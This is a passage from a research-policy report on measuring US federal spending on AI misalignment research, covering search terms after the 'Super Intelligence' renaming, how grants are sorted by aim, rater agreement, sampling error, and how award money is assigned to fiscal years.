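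Terms also go out of use. The government's AI testing office, for example, dropped "safety" from its name. If researchers switched from "AI safety" to a word such as "assurance", a search that relied on the old term would show a fall in funding even if the research stayed the same.

The largest change so far came on September 29, 2026, two days before fiscal year 2027 began, when the President signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", but sets no deadline for the switch. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms (quoted in Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026).

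For now, "super intelligence" covers the same technology as "artificial intelligence" because the executive order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Existing grants and contracts keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm expects new solicitations to use the new term. Applicants often repeat the language of the solicitation, so "artificial intelligence" may become less common in awards from 2027 on. Searching only for the old term would then show a false decline in AI awards.

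Federal agencies still use both the old term, "artificial intelligence", and the new one, "Super Intelligence". The National Science Foundation's page on the subject has a link labelled "Find funding in SI", which runs a search for "artificial intelligence". The interagency group that coordinates AI research now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, but older notices on its NITRD page keep the old term. The Department of Energy recently announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science have "AI" in their titles or descriptions, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

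Searching for both terms only partly solves the problem. "SI" can also match the SI system of units and, in the many databases that ignore capital letters, "Si", the chemical symbol for silicon. The order also makes the word "superintelligence" a less useful clue that an award funds misalignment research. Before September 2026, an abstract that used the word probably meant a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, and losing control of such a system is a central worry in misalignment research. Under the order, the word can also refer to software that sorts medical images.

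Comparing years requires a separate recall figure for each period, based on known awards from that period. Ten known awards across all years are too few for this, so a cautious estimator would report an average for all years and make no claim about growth.

### Having a language model read every abstract

An estimator can download all of an agency's AI awards and use a language model to classify each abstract against a definition of misalignment-focused research, instead of searching for terms. The model can identify a project on reward learning or unintended goals whichever words the researchers used, and can treat "SI" and "AI" as the same thing where the context makes that clear.

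The Federation of American Scientists' *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data* (2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which the government would use AI to analyse the grant applications themselves. Applications detail a project's hypotheses, experiments and methods, so they offer far more evidence of its aim than an abstract does. However, agencies do not generally publish applications, so an outside estimator has to rely on abstracts. The memo does not test how accurately a model sorts grants.

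Any such test should report precision and recall, because overall accuracy is not very informative when the subject is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI awards are about misalignment. A program that rejected every award would be 99% accurate but would find none of the 100. A model that correctly selected 95 of them and wrongly selected 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 awards, would judge 98% of the abstracts correctly. But only 95 of the 293 awards it selected would be relevant, a precision of 32%.

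A precision of 32% is still workable, since a person can read 293 abstracts in a few days and discard the mistakes. Few keyword lists are likely to come close to the 95% recall here. The estimator should check recall against known awards collected separately, as with a keyword search, and should run the same model with the same instructions on every year. Otherwise a change of model could create a false trend, just as a change of vocabulary does.

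NSF and NIH awards come with abstracts, so a language model could replace most of the keyword search for them. It would have little advantage over a search engine for a defence contract whose public description is five words long.

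## Sorting awards by research aim

After a search finds abstracts that might concern misalignment, someone has to decide which of them do and how much of each award's money to count. Careful readers can disagree, so it helps to write down the sorting rule before reading the abstracts.

### Three questions for an abstract

To decide whether an abstract describes misalignment-focused research, a sorter can ask three questions:

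1. What failure do the researchers want to prevent?
2. In what kind of system?
3. Would the result help if the system were capable but had the wrong goal?

The answer to the first question usually determines whether an award belongs in the narrow count. The count includes awards whose researchers worry that a system will competently do something its developers or users did not intend. It excludes awards whose researchers worry that a system lacks skill, that an attacker can fool it, or that it leaks private data.

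The second question catches words such as "safety" that mean something else in another field. It can also separate projects that use similar methods. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 AI conference papers by title and abstract. Its rules classify work on resisting attacks as "reliability" for narrow image-recognition models and as "safety" for language models or agents.

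The third question is for abstracts in which researchers promise to make AI "safer" without saying what might go wrong, as many do. The sorter can ask whether the finished project would prevent, reveal or repair the behaviour of the agent that jumps and dodges well but runs past the coin. If it would do none of these, the word "safer" is not enough to classify the award as misalignment-focused.

Some projects pass all three tests. Shi Feng, for example, studies when and how AI models learn to mislead the people supervising them, according to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026). The private funders Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences support his work, so it does not belong in a federal total. But it is a useful standard of comparison for federal awards, whose aims are often harder to determine.

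### The questions applied to NSF awards

**Human preferences.** NSF awarded Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 for *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. He studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method relies on strong assumptions about what those choices mean. If the assumptions are wrong, even a highly skilled system can learn the wrong goal, so the award belongs in the narrow count. However, the abstract also mentions language models that fail to follow instructions, which may be due to a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

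Xiaorui Liu of North Carolina State University has a $599,991 NSF award titled *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*. His example of a failure is an attack in which a small sticker makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The project would not help a car that read every sign correctly but had learned to value speed over stopping, so the award belongs only in the broad count, although its abstract promises "safer and more dependable AI applications".

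**Code-writing models.** Ziyu Yao has a $674,100 CAREER award, a five-year NSF grant for junior faculty, to study how language models apply syntax, recall knowledge and reason while they write software, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). This is interpretability research, but Yao wants to use it to build better coding systems and doesn't mention concern that a model might have the wrong goal, so the award belongs in the middle count. The answer to the third question is different because Yao also plans to automate much of interpretability work, and methods that need less human labor could help someone find out whether a model is solving a programming task or only passing its tests.

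**Poisoned models.** Weijie Zhao's project is also about interpretability, but it aims to defend models against attackers. According to RIT's *Professor earns NSF CAREER Award to defend AI models from attackers*, he wants to trace harmful outputs back to the inputs or training data that caused them and remove the behaviour without fully retraining the model. This is security research by its stated aim, and the middle count includes it only because that count covers all interpretability work. However, a quick way to remove unwanted behaviour might be just as useful when no attacker had planted it.

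Serena Booth's project starts from the observation that people write poor instructions for AI systems because they have limited information and make common reasoning mistakes, according to Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award For Inferring AI Specifications* (2026). A system that follows a faulty instruction perfectly does something its users did not intend. This describes misalignment, though Booth's opening statement doesn't use the word, so the award probably belongs in the narrow count. A stricter sorter could object that NSF's abstract also covers learning several reward models so that systems can suit different people, which would not obviously correct a wrong goal.

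NSF's $598,252 award to Paul Goelz of Cornell University, *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment*, is harder to classify, despite its title. The project draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Goelz measures how much is lost when a training method has only noisy comparisons between pairs of options to learn from, and he designs methods that guarantee proportionality. A model that serves only the majority is misaligned if its developer wanted it to serve everyone, but if the developer was content with serving the majority, the problem looks more like one of fairness. An estimate should therefore give the total both with and without this award.

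Other titles are even more misleading. NSF's *Semantic Focusing*, a $763,741 award to New York University, has "Human-Model Alignment" in its full title, and NSF's abstract for a companion award mentions "human-model misalignment". Both awards concern the psychology of reading, not AI systems with wrong goals. Language models that predict the next word better have turned out to be worse at explaining how long people take to read a sentence, and the researchers want models that process language more like people do.

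NSF's $500,000 award to Carnegie Mellon University for *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control* is harder to classify. The project deals with vehicles, medical devices and factory machines that work around people, and part of the task is to infer which risks those people perceive. This has some bearing on misalignment, since a machine that frightens its users is not doing what they want. But the abstract mostly concerns poor estimates of risk, so it seems better to leave the award out of the narrow count.

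| Project | Failure the researchers want to prevent | Misalignment by stated aim? | Useful against a wrong goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | System learns the wrong goal from people's choices | Yes | Yes |
| Doctored road signs | Attacker fools the system | No | Hardly |
| Code-writing models | Nobody understands or can improve the model | No | Possibly |
| Poisoned models | Attacker plants harmful behaviour | No | Possibly |
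| Faulty instructions | System follows instructions people got wrong | Probably | Yes |
| Whose preferences? | Model ignores some people's preferences | Unclear | Yes |
| Reading times | Model is a poor guide to human reading | No | No |

### Stated aim or usefulness

The last two columns of the table give different totals. Of the four projects on human preferences, road signs, code-writing models and whose preferences to follow, a strict count by stated aim includes only the first, worth $0.6 million. Adding Goelz's award brings the total to $1.2 million. A generous count by usefulness also includes Yao's award and totals $1.9 million, about three times the strict count.

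The main reason to sort awards by stated aim is that other people can check the classification. The aim is in the abstract, so a critic who disagrees can point to a sentence. Sorting this way also measures how much research the government has paid for with misalignment as the declared target, without anyone having to predict what a project will achieve.

Researchers write abstracts to win grants and to explain them to the public, and may state whichever aim is in fashion. Two teams could do identical work on reward models, one citing alignment as its aim and the other citing helpful household robots. Sorting by aim would count only the first. A policymaker who wants to know how much research might reduce the danger from misalignment has good reason to count both.

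Usefulness is a category with no natural limit, because even faster computers and better programming tools help misalignment researchers. It also fails to separate safety work from ordinary progress in AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that legitimate safety research can advance a system's capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback helps models do what people want, which also makes them much better products.

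Interpretability awards cause most of the difficulty in sorting, because researchers with and without a safety motive may use the same methods and publish similar abstracts.

Silva and Oduro's results give an idea of how much depends on whether interpretability is counted. They found 2,182 papers on safety and assigned each a main topic. Alignment training, the supervision of systems whose work is hard to check, deception and a few smaller topics close to misalignment make up 567 papers, or 26%. Only 14 of those papers were mainly about scheming and deception. Adding the 761 papers on interpretability raises the share to 61%. These figures count papers rather than dollars, and most of the papers had nothing to do with federal grants, but anyone who sorts awards faces a similar choice.

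The choice can matter even more when an award is large. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Its stated purpose is to learn how such models work and how they will affect society, so it belongs in the middle count. Anyone searching a model for a hidden goal would need this kind of access, so someone sorting awards by usefulness would surely include it. Including it adds $9 million to the total, fifteen times the value of Niekum's award.

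Stated aim is the better rule for the narrow count, because a count based on usefulness depends heavily on how broadly the sorter defines it. An estimator can also report the usefulness count and list the awards that account for the difference between the two.

### Awards with more than one aim

Many projects have several aims. One of the three technical parts of NSF award 2442716, for example, develops ways to adapt large models to new tasks without losing earlier capabilities. Another introduces defences for language models, including training that helps them enforce safety rules consistently. Suppose the award were worth $600,000 and an estimator wanted to know how much of it to count as safety research.

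- Main-aim counting assigns the whole award to its most important aim. If that is reliable adaptation to new tasks, safety gets nothing.
- Any-aim counting includes the whole award if safety is among its aims, so safety gets $600,000.
- Fractional counting divides the money. If the three parts cost the same and only one is about safety, safety gets $200,000.

All three are versions of one sum. If award $i$ is worth $a_i$ dollars and the estimator assigns a share $w_i$ of it to the subject, the total is

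$$T = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Under main-aim counting, $w_i$ is 1 if the subject is the award's main aim and 0 otherwise. Under any-aim counting, $w_i$ is 1 if the subject is one of the award's aims and 0 otherwise. Under fractional counting, $w_i$ can be any value from 0 to 1.

Counting each award under its main aim works well for comparing many subjects, because each dollar appears once and the shares add up to 100%. *Using Artificial Intuition in Distinct, Minimalist Classification of Scientific Abstracts* (2025) describes a language-model method, built on NSF award abstracts, that aims for a set of labels in which each abstract falls under only one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise assigns each AI paper to only one of eight categories. But main-aim counting misses spending on a subject that is often a second aim and seldom the first, as misalignment may well be in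 grants for robotics or language technology.

Any-aim counting includes that work but overstates its cost. If an estimator used this method for every subject and added up the results, the total would exceed the money spent.

Fractional counting seems the fairest of the three, but abstracts almost never give a budget for each aim, so the shares are guesses. Official statisticians face the same problem when a budget item covers both research and other activities. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, allows them to estimate the research share with fixed coefficients, which should be made public. Anyone estimating misalignment spending could likewise publish the share they assign to each award.

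As a compromise, Silva and Oduro used a three-point score instead of percentages. Their model gave each paper a 1 if safety was a side note, a 2 if it was one of several equal goals and a 3 if it was the primary goal. They then dropped the papers that scored 1, which removed nearly a third of the 3,172 papers that had passed a first screening for safety. The same score would work for awards. The low total would include only awards that score 3, and the higher total would add those that score 2.

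### How often two sorters agree

One way to test a sorting rule is to have two people apply it separately. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of awards they put in the same category, but this makes the rule look more reliable than it is when few awards are on the subject.

When few awards qualify as misalignment research, two sorters can have high overall agreement even if they disagree on most of the awards that either one picks. Suppose they each read the same 100 abstracts and pick 5, with 3 picks in common. They agree on 96 of the 100 abstracts, but on only 3 of the 7 that at least one of them picked.

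Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each sorter had picked as many abstracts as they did, but at random. In the example, both would pick a given abstract 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would reject it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

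Silva and Oduro found the same effect when they had a second language model repeat the judgement of whether safety or ethics was more than a side note in each paper. The two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance, which lowers kappa. Kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.79. One of the researchers also read the 34 disputed cases from this step and sided with the original model in 29.

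The best evidence on grants comes from *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), in which three people separately read 651 descriptions of private grants to American universities and decided whether each named research as its purpose. All three agreed on 77% of the descriptions, which accounted for 91% of the dollars after weighting the sample to represent all the grants. Kappa for each pair of readers was between 0.51 and 0.64. When the first reader reclassified 150 descriptions some weeks later as research, not research or unclear, only 75% of the answers were the same.

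The three readers agreed on 91% of the dollars, but the estimated total still varied by $3.93 billion depending on which reader's decisions were used. That range was 2.7 times the width of the interval for sampling error. The readers later discussed the 152 descriptions on which they had split and reached a unanimous decision on every one. In 46 of the 84 cases where only one reader had originally said "research", the group overturned the majority and settled on "research".

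Koomullil's readers had much less information than an NSF abstract provides, since a typical description was a phrase such as "General support". But they only had to recognise research, while someone sorting AI awards has to distinguish one research aim from another, so it is hard to say which task is easier. It would be sensible to have at least two people sort the awards and discuss any they disagree about, and the estimator should publish the dollar value of those disagreements.

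High agreement doesn't make the definition right. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) for papers from overlapping conferences. Silva and Oduro's safety category was narrower because Roytburg and Miller's included robustness and explainability. Each team could apply its rules perfectly and still report a different amount of safety research.

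### The Federation of American Scientists' count

The best-known attempt to sort federal AI grants by aim is the Federation of American Scientists study of trustworthy AI at NSF in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The study focuses on the computing directorate because it is NSF's main funder of AI research.

They began with NSF's public award search, restricted to that directorate, and entered nine general terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning", the abbreviations of those four, and "computer vision". The analysts wanted to catch nearly every AI grant before looking for trustworthy AI, so they accepted many irrelevant results. The search returned about 1,000 grants a year.

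They gave each grant a random number and kept the 100 with the lowest numbers from each year, 500 in all. They then read the titles and abstracts and gave each grant a main research direction, plus a second and third where these stood out. Four directions covered trustworthy AI (interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy), and two covered other AI research. "Capabilities" included work to make AI systems more competent and general resources such as university computing clusters. "Application" included the use of existing methods in other fields, such as using machine learning to analyse rainfall in a climate study. They labelled grants that were not about AI "other" and excluded them.

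Projects whose main aim was trustworthy AI received 10–15% of the AI money, with no clear trend over the five years. When the analysts also counted projects with trustworthy AI as a second or third aim, the share rose to about 18%. Counting these projects changed the estimate less than the choice of which subjects to include.

The analysts warned that their results depended heavily on individual judgement, and they published the sample with the category they gave each grant. They did not report how often two people agreed on a category.

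The study has no category for misalignment. About 6% of the money went to robustness and safety, which covers research on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, research on systems that attackers can fool, and research that identifies other risks. That 6% is not a reliable ceiling for misalignment, because a project like Niekum's, which studies human preferences and aims to "practically improve AI systems", could easily have been classed as capabilities, as could Booth's work on faulty instructions. The share for misalignment might be a small part of the 6%, or it might lie partly outside trustworthy AI as the Federation defined it.

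### How precise are the shares?

Sorting is difficult, and a sample of 500 is also small for a subject such as interpretability, which receives about 2% of the money. The relevant sample is even smaller because many of the 500 were not AI grants. The published text does not give the number of AI grants.

Suppose there were 300. If the grants were of equal size, 2% would be just six of them. A standard method for small counts, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that fit such a sample reasonably well:

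$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3% when the observed share $\hat{p}$ is 0.02, the sample size $n$ is 300 and $z$ is 1.96. For the 6% in robustness and safety, which would be 18 grants, it runs from 3.8% to 9.3%.

The assumed 300 AI grants in the sample may be too many. NSF funded about 500 new AI projects across the whole agency in fiscal year 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 with More to Come*. If the number was similar in earlier years and NSF used a similar definition of AI, at most about half of the 1,000 yearly search results were AI grants, which would leave at most 250 in the sample. A smaller number would not change the answer much. With only 200 AI grants, the interval for a 2% share widens to 0.8%–5.0%.

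Figures for single years are much less certain. With 60 AI grants in a year, 2% is about one grant, and the interval for one grant out of 60 runs from 0.3% to 8.9%. Such small samples also cast some doubt on the study's most striking trend, the rise of privacy research from under 1% of AI money to over 6%. The study's summary lists these figures as 0.1% and about 5%. In a sample of this size, the rise could be a change from no grants, or one small one, to four. If privacy grants were equally common in both years and the two samples contained four in total, there would be about a 6% chance that all four fell in the later year. The rise may well be real, but the sample is not strong evidence for it.

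The calculation so far covers shares of grants, but the Federation estimated shares of money, which are less certain because a few awards are very large. During those years NSF funded a $10 million centre that studies, among other things, how to defend models against hostile inputs, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If NSF had recorded this as a single award, the sample had included it, and the other 299 AI grants in the sample had averaged $500,000, the centre would have made up 6.3% of the sample's dollars, slightly more than the study's entire share for robustness and safety. But the sample included only about one search result in ten, so it would probably have missed the centre and understated robustness funding. The true intervals for dollars are therefore wider than those above, but calculating how much wider would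 require the amounts of the sampled awards.

### From shares to dollars

The Federation put NSF's AI research spending at nearly $800 million a year, and GovCIO Media reports slightly more for fiscal year 2023. The third column below shows each share multiplied by $800 million.

| Research | Share of AI money | If the share holds across NSF | If only the computing directorate funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
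| Interpretability | 2% | $16 million | $9 million |
| Fairness | 2% | $16 million | $9 million |
| Robustness and safety | 6% | $48 million | $26 million |
| All trustworthy AI, by main aim | 10–15% | $80–120 million | $43–65 million |
| All trustworthy AI, by any aim | 18% | $144 million | $78 million |

Sampling error alone makes the $16 million for interpretability anything from about $7 million to $34 million.

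The third column also assumes that the computing directorate's shares hold for all of NSF, although the directorate supplied only 54% of the agency's AI spending in 2024. The last column assumes instead that the other directorates fund no trustworthy AI, and so applies the shares to about $430 million. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. A biology programme that uses AI to analyse cells probably funds little interpretability research, but the engineering directorate may fund a good deal of research on the reliability of robots and power systems. True spending could even exceed the third column's estimates if engineers devote a larger share of their AI research to such work than computer scientists do.

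The estimate also assumes that the share for misalignment has not changed since the sample ended in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Several of the NSF awards described above are about problems with language models that few people were studying in 2018. The share has probably risen since the sample ended, but the study gives no baseline for measuring the rise.

The Federation's analysts estimated that NSF programmes devoted to trustworthy AI amounted to about $20 million a year. If trustworthy AI as a whole received $80–120 million, most of the money came through ordinary grant competitions, and an estimate based only on programme names would have missed at least three-quarters of it.

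### Later counts

Nobody appears to have repeated the Federation's count for later years. In a 2025 memo for the same organisation, Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security, but does not estimate how much they already spend on these areas. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) covers far more projects, 58,746 from fiscal year 2025, and classes 15.9% of them as AI. Its categories describe what the AI is for, such as discovering drugs or combining data, so they do not identify research on misalignment.

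A new sorter could start with the Federation's published sample and apply the three questions to each abstract. That would take a few days and give the first direct estimate for misalignment in those years, but 500 grants are too few for a precise one. If 3 out of 300 AI grants were misalignment-focused, the 95% interval for their share would run from about 0.3% to 2.9%, or $3 million to $23 million a year at $800 million. Finding none would still be consistent with a share of up to 1.3%, or about $10 million a year. For a much more precise estimate, the sorter would have to read all of the roughly 5,000 grants that the original search returned, or have a language model read them and then check its choices by hand.

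## Converting awards into yearly federal dollars

After deciding which awards to count, an estimator must assign their money to years. The same award can add more than a million dollars to a given year or nothing, depending on the method. They must also remove money that isn't federal and add federal support that has no award record.

### One award, counted three ways

Suppose NSF gives a university $1.2 million for four years of research on misaligned agents, starting on October 1, the first day of the federal fiscal year. A private foundation gave NSF a quarter of the money, so the federal share is $900,000.

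One method counts an award's full value in the year it starts. Another counts obligations in the year NSF makes them, so the result depends on the type of grant. Under NSF's definitions, it obligates a standard grant in full in the initial award, but funds a continuing grant in annual instalments from each year's appropriation. The third method estimates spending by dividing the award evenly over its life, as NSF does when it reports the "annualized" size of its awards.

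| Method | Year 1 | Year 3 | Federal part, year 1 | Federal part, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full award value | $1,200,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Obligations, standard grant | $1,200,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Obligations, continuing grant | $300,000 | $300,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Estimated spending | $300,000 | $300,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

If the project goes to plan, every row adds up to the same amount over four years. An estimator who adds up the full value of every award active in each year will count this award four times, as $4.8 million.

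For a continuing grant, the full value includes money that NSF has not yet committed. Later instalments depend on satisfactory progress and available funds, according to *Chapter VI* of NSF's guide to award rules. NSF can reduce them, although it says it rarely does so without major unexpected budget constraints. NSF's records give both the intended total and the amount awarded so far, so the estimate depends on which figure is used.

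Few awards start neatly on October 1. The general formula for estimated federal spending in fiscal year $y$ is

$$S_y = \sum_i w_i f_i a_i \frac{m_{iy}}{M_i}$$

where $a_i$ and $w_i$ are again the award's value and the share of it that counts, $f_i$ is the federal fraction, $M_i$ the award's length in months and $m_{iy}$ the number of those months that fall in year $y$. If the example award started on July 1 instead, only 3 of its 48 months would fall in the first fiscal year. Estimated federal spending for that year would be $56,250, while a standard grant would still show an obligation of $900,000.

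Spreading an award evenly over its term is only a guess about how researchers spend the money. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, gives figures for an NSF award on social media misinformation that was due to run from July 2021 to June 2025. When NSF terminated it in April 2025, about 95% of its term had passed, but the government had paid out $513,101 of the $881,188 obligated, or 58%. Part of the gap may be costs that the university had not yet claimed. Universities can also extend most NSF grants once, by up to 12 months, without asking for approval or receiving more money. A 12-month extension would cut the example award's average from $300,000 a year to $240,000.

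### What a change of grant type does to a trend

Suppose NSF starts one $1.2 million project like this every year and funds each as a continuing grant. Once four are running, it obligates $1.2 million a year. If it then makes the next award a standard grant, it obligates $1.2 million that year for the new project and $900,000 for the three older ones. Obligations rise by 75% to $2.1 million, although the amount of research is the same. If NSF has only $1.2 million to spend, it has $300,000 left after funding the older projects, a quarter of the amount required for one standard grant.

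In 2025, NSF committed about $8.17 billion, roughly as much as in 2024, but the number of new research grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800, according to a *Science* analysis summarised in Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*. NSF cut new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100 and paid some existing ones early. NIH began requiring half of its remaining awards for the year to receive all their money upfront, The Transmitter reported.

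The effect is clearest in NSF's graduate fellowships. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disrupted research grants, analysed these fellowships using federal spending records.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fellowships | 2,036 | 1,500 | −26% |
| Obligations | $228.3m | $386.7m | +69% |
| Outlays | $216.0m | $229.1m | +6% |

Obligations would show a sharp increase in a year when NSF supported a quarter fewer new students. Outlays avoid that error but are slow to reflect a cut, because students from earlier years are still drawing their stipends. Estimated spending is the safer measure of a trend in misalignment research, ideally reported with the number of new awards.

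Delays can distort obligations too. By early September 2026, NSF had made over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years, according to Zhang (2026) of the American Institute of Physics. But NSF can use its 2026 research money over two years, and a budget document in OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities* estimates that $1.7 billion, almost a quarter of the account, would remain uncommitted on October 1, 2026. If NSF awards that money in fiscal year 2027, obligations will look unusually low for 2026 and unusually high for 2027.

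### Money to leave out

When a foundation gives money to an agency, as Open Philanthropy did for an NSF programme on safe AI, the award database may show the whole award as the agency's. Counting all of it as federal would overstate federal funding by a third in the example. If the foundation pays the university directly, the federal record contains only the federal part, so subtracting the foundation's share would understate federal funding.

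**Subawards.** If the university passes $400,000 of its $1.2 million to a partner, USAspending lists that subaward separately. The main award already includes it, so adding the two would wrongly give $1.6 million. The estimator should count only the main award. Separate awards for a joint project, such as the two that NSF made for work on the mathematics of generative AI, all belong in the total.

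A contract's potential value, or ceiling, is the most an agency might pay under it, and can be far above its obligations, the amount the agency has committed. In the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted, potential value was 1.4 times obligations up to January 2022, 6.8 times in the next period and almost 13 times in the latest one. Agencies place orders under many of these contracts as needs arise and may never reach the ceiling, so an estimate should use obligations.

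The estimate should include university overhead, which pays for things like buildings and administration, because it is a federal cost. Overhead matters when comparing federal grants with private ones, since foundations often pay less of it. If a university charges 50% on top of all direct research costs, the $1.2 million example award covers $800,000 of research and $400,000 of overhead. At 15%, it would cover about $1.04 million of research. NSF tried to limit universities' overhead rates to 15% in May 2025, but a court struck the policy down, and NSF returned to each university's negotiated rate, according to NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025). New awards include a term that would apply the limit if the courts later allow it.

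### Support without a topic label

Some federal support for misalignment research is never recorded under that subject. A graduate fellowship pays for a student, and the spending records group fellows by university, so a search of abstracts would miss a student who works on deceptive models. Twenty such students at an assumed $50,000 a year would cost $1 million. Four government researchers would cost the same if their salaries, benefits and equipment came to $250,000 each. Either group would match the lowest estimates of total federal spending on misalignment research.

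Free computing is harder to value. A team that uses Northeastern University's NSF-funded platform to look for hidden goals in a model receives a service but no grant of its own. The estimator can include either a share of the platform's cost or a price for the team's use of it, but including both would count the same money twice.

### Cancelled awards

If NSF cancels the example award after two years, with $600,000 spent, estimated spending stops at that point. The effect on obligations depends on the type of grant. For a standard grant, a list of transactions shows $1.2 million in year one and minus $600,000 in the year of the cancellation, while a list of current award totals may show only $600,000, without the original $1.2 million. For a continuing grant, NSF had not yet obligated the last two instalments, so it has nothing to take back.

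This became a practical problem in 2025, when NSF terminated awards it judged inconsistent with its priorities, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. By May 21, its public list had 1,752 awards totalling $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). The STEM education directorate accounted for 839 of the awards and 65% of the money.

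The $1.4 billion seems to include money that researchers had already spent. Grant Witness' *Methods* measures the loss as obligations minus outlays and leaves out reinstated awards. By that measure, the MIT award counts as $368,087 instead of $881,188. The total for all terminated NSF awards was $692.96 million in Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, reports a total of $762.46 million by June and attributes the new figure to a decision to freeze each award's unspent balance at the first disruption. The tracker had also added 19 newly disrupted awards that spring, so the change of method may not account for all of the $70 million increase.

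Little of this money appears as a correction in NSF's research budget. The White House (2026) reports $89 million in recoveries of unpaid obligations in NSF's main research account for fiscal year 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's tables from the previous year show $29 million for 2024. The education directorate has a separate account, which explains at least part of why so little of the money appears in the main one.

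Courts reversed some of the terminations. After a federal judge in California ruled in favour of University of California researchers, NSF reinstated 114 awards by June 30, 2025, and restored their unspent money. On July 30 it suspended awards to UCLA worth about $90 million, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*. NSF argued that a suspension was temporary and so not a termination. The judge rejected this on August 12 because the suspensions had no end date, and NSF restored the awards immediately (Science, 2025). In a separate case, a judge declined to order NSF to restore more than 1,600 awards worth over $1 billion, according to Lakhani's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation* (2025).

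There is no complete official count of reinstatements. When Ross (2026) described the suspension of 18 awards at UC Berkeley in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, NSF had not updated its public list since June 2025. Two of those awards had already been terminated and restored once. Ross notes that suspensions don't appear in public grant records, so an estimator would treat the suspended awards as active.

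### Were AI safety awards among them?

Some AI awards were terminated, but there is no confirmed case of a misalignment-focused one. An undated tally in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, apparently from before the largest university-wide cuts, lists 85 terminated awards from the computing directorate, worth $44.6 million, or 7% of the money. One terminated award funded work on teaching people about AI. Its recipient suspected it was cut because the abstract contained the word "misinformation", according to a *New York Times* story in The Spokesman-Review. Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025) lists a $566,128 NSF award for deep learning in drug research, which uses AI but doesn't study its safety.

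Safety research was most exposed to university-wide cuts, because NSF did not choose awards for those cuts mainly by subject. Nearly 200 of the terminations reported by May 2025 were part of a general cut at Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity* (2025). NSF had earlier funded a Harvard project on assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour, and a UCLA project on checking AI programs' safety and aligning them with human values. It is unclear whether NSF cut either award.

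The UCLA suspensions, which lasted about two weeks, included six awards, worth $2.7 million, from Robust Intelligence, a programme that funds many kinds of AI research. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re National Science Foundation's Suspension of Grants* (2025), NSF's lawyer told the court that the agency had spared some UCLA awards on topics of critical public importance. The order doesn't name the topics.

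Checking the award numbers of known safety projects against the tracker's full table would settle most of this. The abstracts alone may not be enough, because the philosopher Robert Crease found that NSF's database entry for his terminated award had an abstract apparently from a different project.

### What an estimate should state

For someone else to reproduce a yearly total, the estimator needs to publish:

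- the databases and fields used, and the date of the download
- whether the amounts are award values, obligations or estimated spending, and how the estimator spread them over fiscal years
- how the estimate treats private money, subawards, overhead and contract ceilings
- any amounts added for fellowships, computing and government staff, with the assumed cost of each
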